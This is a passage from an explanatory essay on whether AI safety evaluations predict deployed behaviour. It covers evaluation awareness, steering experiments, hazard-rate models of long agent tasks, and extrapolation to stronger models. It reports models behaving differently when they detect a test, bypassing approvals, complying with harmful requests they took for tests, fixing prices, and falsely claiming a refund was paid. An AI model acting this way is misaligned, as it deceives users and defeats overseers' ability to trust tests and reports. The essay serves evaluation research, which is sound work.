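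Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly, which is called steering. They record the activity on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether someone is watching, and calculate the difference. Adding that difference while the model runs should strengthen the corresponding idea, and subtracting it should weaken it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic found that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from awareness of being tested in some cases made it more likely to misbehave in scenarios that gave it a tempting opportunity.

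Anthropic repeated the experiment on Mythos 5, using 200 scenarios in which models had often mentioned being tested. It suppressed three patterns of internal activity related to evaluation. Suppressing one, which came from examples of agents behaving differently when observed, clearly reduced mentions of testing and increased misbehaviour. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authorization that the model couldn't verify and in bypassing required approvals. Power-seeking and self-preservation stayed rare.

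The other two patterns had smaller and less consistent effects. As a control, Anthropic suppressed five patterns with irrelevant content, such as a train arriving versus leaving. Some of these changed the misbehaviour score by a comparable amount. So the experiment suggests that awareness was preventing some misbehaviour, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much.

In the runs that changed most, Mythos 5 often still identified the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its answer. Anthropic infers that awareness of being tested may affect whether the model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one. A test that measures only whether a model can spot an ethical problem would miss this effect.

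Other studies find little or no effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing statements about testing had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings.

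Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it sees no real-world consequences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a later model, describes cases of this kind in an early version. The model's internal activity indicated that it thought the setting was fake and a test of whether it would refuse, yet it complied. The same habit would be dangerous if the model mistook a real situation for a simulation.

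The size and even the direction of the bias therefore depend on the model and the test. An evaluator can't correct for awareness by multiplying every test result by the same factor.

### Does awareness grow with capability?

Several comparisons suggest newer and more capable models recognise tests more often. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. Bharadwaj describes research by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often, and that this inflates their measured safety.

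The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports a test in which Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, which would fit a link between evaluation awareness and capability. However, the models come from different companies, and differences in their training could also explain the scores.

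Model size alone is a poor predictor of how often a model mentions a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open-weight models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and sampled three answers to each. Another model judged whether the answers showed any awareness of being tested. Olmo3-32B showed awareness in 6.1% of its answers and the smaller Olmo3-7B in 3.2%, but the two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, had almost the same rate as each other. The largest model, Nemotron3-49B, had the lowest rate, 0.17%. Most of the positive cases were weak or ambiguous.

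A model can also become more aware of tests without mentioning them more often. Heidari and colleagues used a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real conversations. The probe did better than chance in all six models, but its score for a prompt was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test in its answer. In the Olmo models, the internal distinction was already present before they were trained to follow instructions, and it became clearer during that training.

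Models can recognise a test without saying so, so how often they mention testing is only a lower limit on their awareness. It may become a worse measure if developers discourage such mentions. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied a model that researchers had trained to use a certain coding convention more often in tests. They resampled its reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. A 7% gap remained between its use of the convention in tests and elsewhere, and in a smaller model the gap was 65%. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, a forum post on similar models, found that they mentioned nearly all of their awareness by default, but had substantial unspoken awareness when the author told them to answer without reasoning.

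Mythos 5 was not dramatically more aware of being tested than Anthropic's earlier models, though their awareness was already significant. GPT-5.2 could already identify nearly every traditional test in its suite, so a stronger model has little room to improve on those. It could still get better at recognising realistic tests, or become more inclined to act on what it recognises.

### Why more stress can mean less validity

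Making a test harsher usually means making the situation more unusual, which also makes it easier to recognise as a test. Anthropic had a model rate the scenarios in its behavioural audit from 1 to 10 for how suspicious they were. A request to explain research on money and happiness scored 1. A scenario in which an agent finds a note from an earlier copy of itself on how to undermine the security of its sandbox (the closed computer environment it works in) scored 9 or 10. Every measure of awareness of being tested rose with the score.

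Suppose a model never misbehaves once it recognises a test, and pressure increases both its temptation to misbehave and its chance of recognising the test. The numbers below are invented.

| Pressure | Misbehaviour if the model takes it for real | Chance that it recognises the test | Measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Moderate | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Severe | 40% | 95% | 2% |

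The severe test gives almost the same result as the mild one, although the model would misbehave 20 times as often in a real situation of that severity. An evaluator who saw only the last column might conclude that the model resists extreme pressure well. Oven tests of components don't have this problem, because a component can't recognise a test at any temperature.

Adding realistic detail may not stop a model from recognising a test if the central event is implausible. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. For example, convincing company emails wouldn't hide the test if the story left blackmail as the model's only option.

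### Models that have trained on tests

Earlier tests can also change what is being tested, as overpressure strengthened the Comet specimen. This is less of a risk for a model with fixed weights and no memory between sessions than for metal, because each test can start with an identical copy. The problem arises when tests, or descriptions of them, are included in the next version's training data.

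Training a model on the scenarios it failed may teach it only to pass those scenarios. A model can also learn to behave differently under evaluation from text about tests. The models in *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* had learned from artificial documents that they should use the coding convention when someone was evaluating them, and they did. The researchers planted this difference on purpose, but a model could pick one up by accident from internet text about safety tests.

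Much of a model's training also resembles a test, since an automated grader scores its work. At the start of this stage of training, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its long coding tasks, even though the instructions didn't. That rate stayed roughly constant during training, whereas Mythos 5's rose. In alignment training tasks, about 5% of Mythos 5.1's runs mentioned a grader by the end.

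A model can work as if it is being graded even in conversations that don't mention grading. In one audit, an early version of Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It handled this well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Yet a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described the exchange as a "reward-model scoring example". If the model's care depends partly on expecting a score, it might weaken when the model expects none, though the audit doesn't show whether this is the case.

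Anthropic tries to make its alignment tests harder to recognise by using different prompts, tools and detailed scenarios from those in training, except where it says otherwise. Keeping a test private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from recognising that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9% of the runs in two of OpenAI's private tests as tests.

### Remedies and their limits

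Realistic inputs are the most promising remedy, because they reduce the difference between R_test and R_use even if nobody knows how awareness affects behaviour. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 labelled simulated traffic as a test slightly less often than real traffic. The other two measures were also lower for simulated traffic, and all three were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real traffic.

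Invented scenarios are harder to make realistic. When Anthropic based audit scenarios on real coding sessions, Mythos 5 showed less awareness of being tested than in fully invented ones. Measured with probes, its awareness was the same as in actual use. But it was still markedly higher than in actual use when measured by translating the model's internal activity into words or by asking the model afterwards how artificial the session seemed. The three measures agreed only weakly with one another, so an evaluator who used only the probes might have concluded that the problem was solved. Anthropic also uses real sessions sparingly, since they can tie the audit too closely to one situation and contain text that a different model wrote.

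AISI has built a tool that imitates realistic deployment environments, but its report on frontier AI trends still lists increasing evaluation awareness as a caveat to its sabotage tests.

There may be a limit to how realistic a test of an extreme event can be. An agent that found a real plan to steal its own weights might also suspect a test. In that case R_use would be high for this kind of event, and a recognisable test could still predict the agent's behaviour. If a real event would not arouse suspicion, the same test would be badly biased. Anthropic says it can't yet tell which is true, because it has no reliable source of comparable high-stakes transcripts from real use.

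Evaluators can instead discard the runs in which a model mentions a test. This removes some of the bias, but it keeps every run in which the model noticed the test and said nothing. It also discards a disproportionate share of the most suspicious scenarios, so the remaining runs represent milder conditions than the evaluator set out to test. When awareness is common, too little usable evidence may remain. Heidari and colleagues mention a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

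Developers can suppress a model's awareness of being tested as a sensitivity analysis. If its behaviour barely changes, they have some reassurance. But the patterns that researchers suppress can contain other things. Anthropic confirmed that one of the three patterns it suppressed may also make the model friendlier and more conversational. Strong steering can also damage a model's output, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned empty answers.

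Monitoring a model after release is like measuring a car's exhaust on the road rather than in a laboratory. Anthropic says that its earlier models behaved in use broadly as its tests had led it to expect, and gives this as one reason for its confidence in the tests of Mythos 5. This is useful evidence about common behaviour, but much weaker evidence about behaviour in rare situations that few users have yet created. Monitoring also finds a harmful response only after the model has given it.

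## Do short tests predict behaviour over long tasks and deployments?

Developers would like to use short tests to forecast how an agent will behave over a long task or months of service, because monitoring a released model takes as long as the deployment. The forecast depends on how the agent's hazard rate changes over time.

Suppose 90% of an agent's runs get through the first hour without a failure. Engineers often describe such data with a Weibull curve:

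S(t) = exp[−(t/s)ᵏ]

S(t) is the share of runs that have not failed by time t, and s sets the time scale. The hazard falls over time if the shape, k, is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. If 90% of runs survive the first hour, the formula becomes S(t) = 0.9^(tᵏ), with t in hours.

| Shape k | Hazard | No failure after half an hour | After 1 hour | After 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
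| 0.6 | Falling | 93% | 90% | 66% |
| 1 | Constant | 95% | 90% | 35% |
| 1.4 | Rising | 96% | 90% | 7% |

A test that records only whether each run passed gives the same result in all three cases. Recording when each failure happened helps to distinguish them. If k is 0.6, about 67% of the first hour's failures would come in the first half-hour, compared with only 39% if k is 1.4. A thousand runs, with about 100 failures, would be enough to tell these two values apart.

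But they would show the curve's shape only for the first hour, and it could bend later, as it did for gas pipe. For example, an agent might work within its context limit for two hours and then have to replace its earlier work with a summary. One-hour runs would not show what happens after that, however many were done.

### A half-life for AI agents

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and then tested AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, it fitted a curve of success against human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

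Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, T₅₀, is its half-life:

success rate = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would happen if the task were a long chain of steps and the agent could not recover from failing any of them.

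The constant-hazard model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But across AI models, Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, whereas a constant hazard implies about three times.

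People fitted the model worse. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. A half-life of an hour and a half would leave 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, apparently because it halves the rate each time the length doubles.)

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a reanalysis that fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. The parameter clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and was about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard rate throughout the task, but their shape parameter had hardly changed.

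The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, a constant hazard implies that it can do tasks of about 100 seconds with 99% reliability, while a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 implies only about 6 seconds. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, yet its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't report them, partly because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones.

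A more basic problem with using these curves to predict behaviour over time is that the horizon measures a task's difficulty in human time, not how long an agent can run, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as 1,000 one-hour tasks, not one 1,000-hour task. A customer-service agent that handles short requests for six months is closer to doing many short tasks than one long one, and its failures accumulate as it handles more independent requests, even if its hazard never changes.

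### The longest tasks measured so far

Agents have improved so quickly that METR has struggled to find tasks long enough to test them. In early 2026 it estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test suite had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses. In May, METR began warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

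On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The updated suite has longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

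The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's earlier results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would lengthen or shorten every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%.

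A horizon also applies only to the kind of work METR tested. According to METR (2026), horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

### Why a mixture of tasks is misleading

Success rates can differ greatly even within one company's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well coding agents do the work that the company's researchers give them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers choose what to delegate,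 so the rates might be lower for the work they keep.

Differences like these can make a hazard appear to fall when it doesn't. Suppose both rates apply to three-hour tasks and each kind of task has a constant hazard. The half-life would be about 9 hours for monitoring and 1.5 hours for coding. The table shows how an equal mixture of the two would fare as tasks get longer. The last column gives the forecast based on the combined three-hour rate alone, assuming a constant hazard.

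| Task length | Monitoring | Coding | Equal mixture | Forecast from the combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 79% | 25% | 52% | 52% |
| 6 hours | 62% | 6% | 34% | 27% |
| 12 hours | 39% | 0.4% | 20% | 7% |
| 24 hours | 15% | 0.002% | 8% | 0.5% |

The combined rate falls more slowly than the forecast because almost all the successes on long tasks are in monitoring, where the hazard was always low. An analyst who fitted one curve to the mixture would conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as a task goes on, though it doesn't on either kind of task. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

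Horizons measured on benchmarks may also greatly overstate the length of tasks that models can complete in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates horizons on METR's scale from models' scores on a general capability index, then compares them with OpenAI's and Google's figures for internal work. At 80% success, his estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is to be expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. The comparison also depends on how the index scores are converted to horizons. Still, it is one of the few attempts to check horizons against real work, and it suggests that a horizon measured on one kind of work should not be applied to another.

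### What repeated runs add

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this problem with mixtures undermines Ord's second conclusion as well as his first. In Zhao's main model, the chance of completing a task is

p = exp[−Z(t/s)ᵏ]

Z is the difficulty of a task, and k is the shape of the hazard within a task. If the combined success rate across all tasks follows a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, k could be any value of 0.6 or higher, depending on how difficulty varies across tasks. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard, but a curve fitted to the combined results had a shape of 0.53. A fitted shape below 1 therefore doesn't show that the hazard falls as an agent works.

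Running the same task more than once gives a way to separate the two effects. If runs are independent, the chance that two of them both succeed is

p² = exp[−2Z(t/s)ᵏ] = exp[−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)ᵏ]

Requiring two successes therefore has the same effect on the success rate as making every task 2^(1/k) times as long. That is twice as long if the hazard is constant (k = 1), about 3.2 times if k is 0.6, and 1.4 times if k is 2.

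The more likely the second run is to have the same outcome as the first, the less difference the extra requirement makes, and the higher k must be. The agents METR tested often got the same result when they repeated a task. On tasks that take a person 1.5 to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao cites a study by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successes shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 on average. A constant hazard would have shortened it by a factor of four. In Zhao's model, the smaller reduction corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which means a rising hazard.

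Zhao's own analysis used two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older release, the results for the five most capable models pointed to a hazard that rises, at least on average over part of the task. In the newer release, nine of the ten most capable models gave the same result in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

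Even the stronger result assumes that long tasks have the same spread of Z as short ones and that runs of the same task are independent. These data can't verify either assumption. If runs share a fault, such as a broken server, their outcomes will agree more often and the hazard will seem to rise more steeply than it does.

Long tasks may also be harder than short ones, so comparing the two may not show how an agent's behaviour changes over time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An apparent rise in the hazard could come from this unevenness rather than from a change in the agent as it works.

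Within 18 months, researchers have interpreted much the same data as evidence of a constant hazard, a falling one and possibly a rising one. Depending on the interpretation, the agent with 90% survival at one hour would have anywhere from two-thirds to less than a tenth survival at ten hours.

### When earlier steps change later ones

Experiments that follow an agent step by step can show directly whether its earlier steps affect its later ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a simple task that needed no planning. At each turn, the model looked up the numbers listed for some words and added them to a running total. Accuracy fell as the turns went by.

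To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model's next answers were. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower late in the task, so length alone also reduced accuracy.

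Of these two effects, only that of length can explain why a first mistake becomes more likely over time, because an agent that has made no mistakes has none in its context. The effect of the agent's own errors matters in work that can survive a few mistakes, such as a long programming project, because each mistake makes another more likely before anyone has corrected the first.

An agent may also drift from its goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated trading business and then pressured them to pursue a different one. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context. An agent that has spent many steps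 on one kind of action may continue it after its instructions call for another.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents over much longer periods. Each agent ran a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee, in runs that could exceed 20 million tokens. The individual decisions were easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one human who tried, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Agents made mistakes such as misreading a delivery date or forgetting an order, and then rarely recovered. In one run, the model treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

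Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between when an agent's context filled up and when the agent went wrong, so the obvious explanation, that the agents ran out of room for their history, is not well supported. A tester who had assumed this explanation and quickly filled the context with other text might not have reproduced the failure.

All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and today's agents do work that those models could not. The experiments show that an agent's history can affect its later behaviour, but not how a current model's hazard changes over time.

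### Long conversations and stored memories

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in ordinary use. It said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when a user first expressed suicidal intent, but give an answer that went against its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

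In this case, harmful behaviour gets more likely with time, and a test of single messages would miss it. OpenAI later began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. In October 2025 it reported that its latest models had remained more than 95% reliable in tests with long conversations. That improves on a known weakness, but a developer can't tell from one combined figure whether the remaining failures become more common with each message, and would need to know that to predict what happens in a conversation twice as long.

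Memory can carry the effects of earlier work into later sessions, even if each conversation is short. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong et al., 2025) studied agents that store records of past tasks and consult them for similar tasks. The agents tended to produce answers like those in the records, so they repeated old mistakes and stored the results as new examples. Keeping only records that had passed a check reduced the problem.

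Stored experience can also weaken safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after it had built up a memory of its own past work, even though nobody had attacked it or changed its weights. Tests of a newly installed agent would therefore have made it look safer than it would be after some weeks of use, and its developer couldn't have corrected the forecast without knowing what the agent would be asked to do.

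### Unfinished work and harmful work

Most data on long tasks measure whether an agent finishes, not whether it does harm. An agent that gives up after an hour may fail without harming anyone, while one that deletes someone else's files to complete its task can still pass a test scored only on the result. METR checks for runs that gamed the scoring and corrects their scores, but its time horizons still measure completed work.

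A model can score well on Vending-Bench while behaving badly. Early in 2026 Andon Labs, which developed the test, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made record profits in a later version. The model had also agreed with competitors to fix prices and told a customer that it had paid a refund when it hadn't. A developer who looked only at its bank balance would have concluded that the model had improved.

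Harmful behaviour is also much rarer than unfinished work, so evaluators have far fewer events to use in estimating the shape k. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in 0.1% of one-hour runs. The chance that it does so at least once in 100 hours of continuous work is 1.6% if k is 0.6, 9.5% if k is 1, and 47% if k is 1.4. An evaluator would need about 100,000 one-hour runs to see 100 harmful events, and those runs would provide no information about the other 99 hours.

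Evaluators also can't infer how the hazard of harm changes over a run from data on how often agents fail to finish tasks. An agent's own errors might make it less and less able to complete a task without making it more willing to deceive anyone. Failure also limits harm, because a run that breaks down after an hour can't cause harm in its tenth hour. As agents get better at finishing long tasks, they spend more time in conditions that earlier agents seldom reached. The total harm per run could therefore rise even if the hazard of harm in each hour stayed the same.

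### How to observe a changing hazard

The simplest improvement is to record the time of the first failure in every run. An evaluator can then calculate the hazard for each hour:

hazard in an hour = runs that fail during it / runs still going at its start

If 50 of 1,000 runs fail in the first hour and 20 of the remaining 950 fail in the second, the hazard has fallen from 5% to 2.1%. But it may have fallen only because runs of the tasks the agent was most likely to fail dropped out early. Running each task many times lets the evaluator calculate the hazard for each task separately, which removes the effect of mixing easy tasks with hard ones.

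An agent may fail more often late in a task because of its history or because the task gets harder towards the end. To separate the two, an evaluator could stop a run after three hours, copy the files and the rest of the environment, and have two agents do the same remaining work. One would keep the full context, and the other would start with only a short, accurate summary. If the agent with the full context fails more often over many such pairs, its history is probably the cause. The comparison is imperfect, because the summary may leave out something useful.

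Zhao suggests a related experiment in which agents attempt longer and longer portions of the same task, repeating each portion several times. Researchers could also insert errors at chosen points to see which agents recover and which go on to make more mistakes.

To test whether agents misbehave more often after months of service, a developer could compare agents of different ages in the same week. Following a single group over time would not be enough, because changes in users and instructions also alter a deployed model's behaviour from week to week. If agents with six months of memory misbehave more often than newly started ones doing the same work, the risk is rising with age, and clearing or checking their memory at intervals should help. If the rates are the same, clearing it would lose useful notes without reducing misbehaviour.

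## Do results from one model predict the behaviour of a stronger one?

An agent with one month of memory and an agent with six can run on the same model. Developers usually replace that model before long, often with a stronger one, and then have to decide how much of what they learned from the old model applies to the new one.

A successor is a new design, so using an older model's results to predict its behaviour breaks the third validity condition, that the test units are like those deployed. The older results are still informative if something connects the two models, such as a steady trend or a training method the developer used for both.

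How well one model's results predict a stronger model's behaviour depends on whether the developer wants to predict pretraining loss, task performance or dispositions. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Task performance is what the model can do, such as fix a program or solve a puzzle. Dispositions are what it tends to do, such as deceive a user or respect a restriction. A successor's dispositions can get worse even as its pretraining loss and task performance improve.

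### How engineers retest a changed product

Engineers sometimes reuse earlier test results when a product changes. AEC-Q100, the Automotive Electronics Council's standard for testing chips used in cars, groups chips into families that share the main manufacturing processes and materials. A manufacturer can count some test results from one member of a family towards the approval of another. For each kind of change to a chip, such as a smaller die or a new moulding compound, a table in the standard lists which stress tests to consider repeating.

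This works because engineers have a good idea which failure mechanisms a change can affect. A new moulding compound might let in moisture, so they repeat the humidity tests. Nobody has a comparable table for language models, where training aimed at one behaviour can alter others, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

In US aviation, some changes are too large for this approach. Under section 21.19 of the federal aviation regulations, a manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate if a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that it requires a substantially complete investigation of compliance. A model with new pretraining and new abilities is closer to this case than to a chip in a new package.

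AI evaluators sometimes argue from similarity. METR concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating on their own. It later judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk incremental improvement, with no risk-critical changes in its architecture, training incentives or access to tools and resources. It also measured the new model's 50% time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, which was in line with the trend. METR therefore used similarity to make a forecast and a new measurement to check it. Union Carbide did not do both when it relied on its black resin.

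### Pretraining loss

Loss has the most regular history of the three quantities, and so offers the best case for extrapolation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. Give the model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next, "chocolate". Do this for every token in a text, take the natural logarithm of each probability, average them and reverse the sign:

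L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. A better predictor has a lower L, which researchers also call log-perplexity.

As developers increase a model's size, its training data or the computing used to train it, loss falls predictably along a power law, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes. For computing, C, a common form is

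L = L₀ + A × C⁻ᵃ

L₀ is the loss that no amount of computing would remove, and A and a are constants from the fit. Each tenfold increase in computing shrinks the rest of the loss by the same percentage. If that part starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% each time, three tenfold increases lower the loss by 0.1, then 0.09, then 0.081. If computing grows steadily, loss should therefore fall more and more slowly.

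The log-perplexity of OpenAI's successive models began falling faster in 2026, where standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's internal measurements of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Researchers at METR analysed these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean) grew by about 2% a year before the break and by about 17% a year after it.

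Extending the old line from February to November would have predicted a fall of about 0.017 rather than about 0.117. The exact size of the break is uncertain because it is estimated from so few models. METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how analysts fit the trend, according to a Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI had little held-out data and that its models have not all split text into tokens the same way.

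If the break is real, it doesn't necessarily contradict the scaling laws, which relate loss to compute for a given way of training, whereas OpenAI's chart shows loss by date. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would help to show whether OpenAI moved faster along the old curve or onto a new one. In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that the break appeared because OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the faster fall may not last, and extending the new line could be as misleading as extending the old one.

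A developer can reduce some of this uncertainty by training small models with the new method and extrapolating to a large one. But the benefit of a method can depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new architecture makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient, but makes runs that use 100,000 times as much compute 4 times as efficient. Some methods make small models worse but improve large ones. A trial on small models could lead the developer to reject such a method, or to underestimate the large model it would produce.

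### Task performance

Even a perfect forecast of loss would be an unreliable guide to what a finished model can do. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's data, although they were released almost three years apart, so tracking loss alone would have missed most of the progress between them.

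In 2026, loss began to fall much faster, but Epoch AI's and METR's indices, which each combine many benchmarks, showed no matching change in trend. Techkoll reports METR's tentative explanation that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning. A model could improve at this, and so score higher on benchmarks, with little change in its loss.

Trends on capability indices have also changed pace suddenly, sometimes at different times for different developers. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both trends looked fairly straight before and after the change. A forecaster could have predicted most new models well from the previous few and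 still been badly wrong about the ones that used a new kind of training.

A change in the rate of progress on one kind of task does not imply a change on others. Epoch AI found that three of its four capability measures accelerated around the time of the first reasoning models. The fourth, based on unusual programming tasks, fitted a single straight line. Those tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions.

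Forecasts are hardest when every existing model scores close to zero. People can solve the environments in ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, but frontier models scored under 1% when the test launched in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

Steady improvement can produce a jump like this. Suppose a puzzle takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of such puzzles. At 90% per step it solves 12%, at 95% it solves 36%, and at 98% it solves 67%. An evaluator who knew only that the first model solved about 1% of the puzzles would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from, like the engineers whose 30 devices all survived at 10 °C. Measuring success at each step would have given an earlier signal, as measuring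 dimming did for the LEDs.

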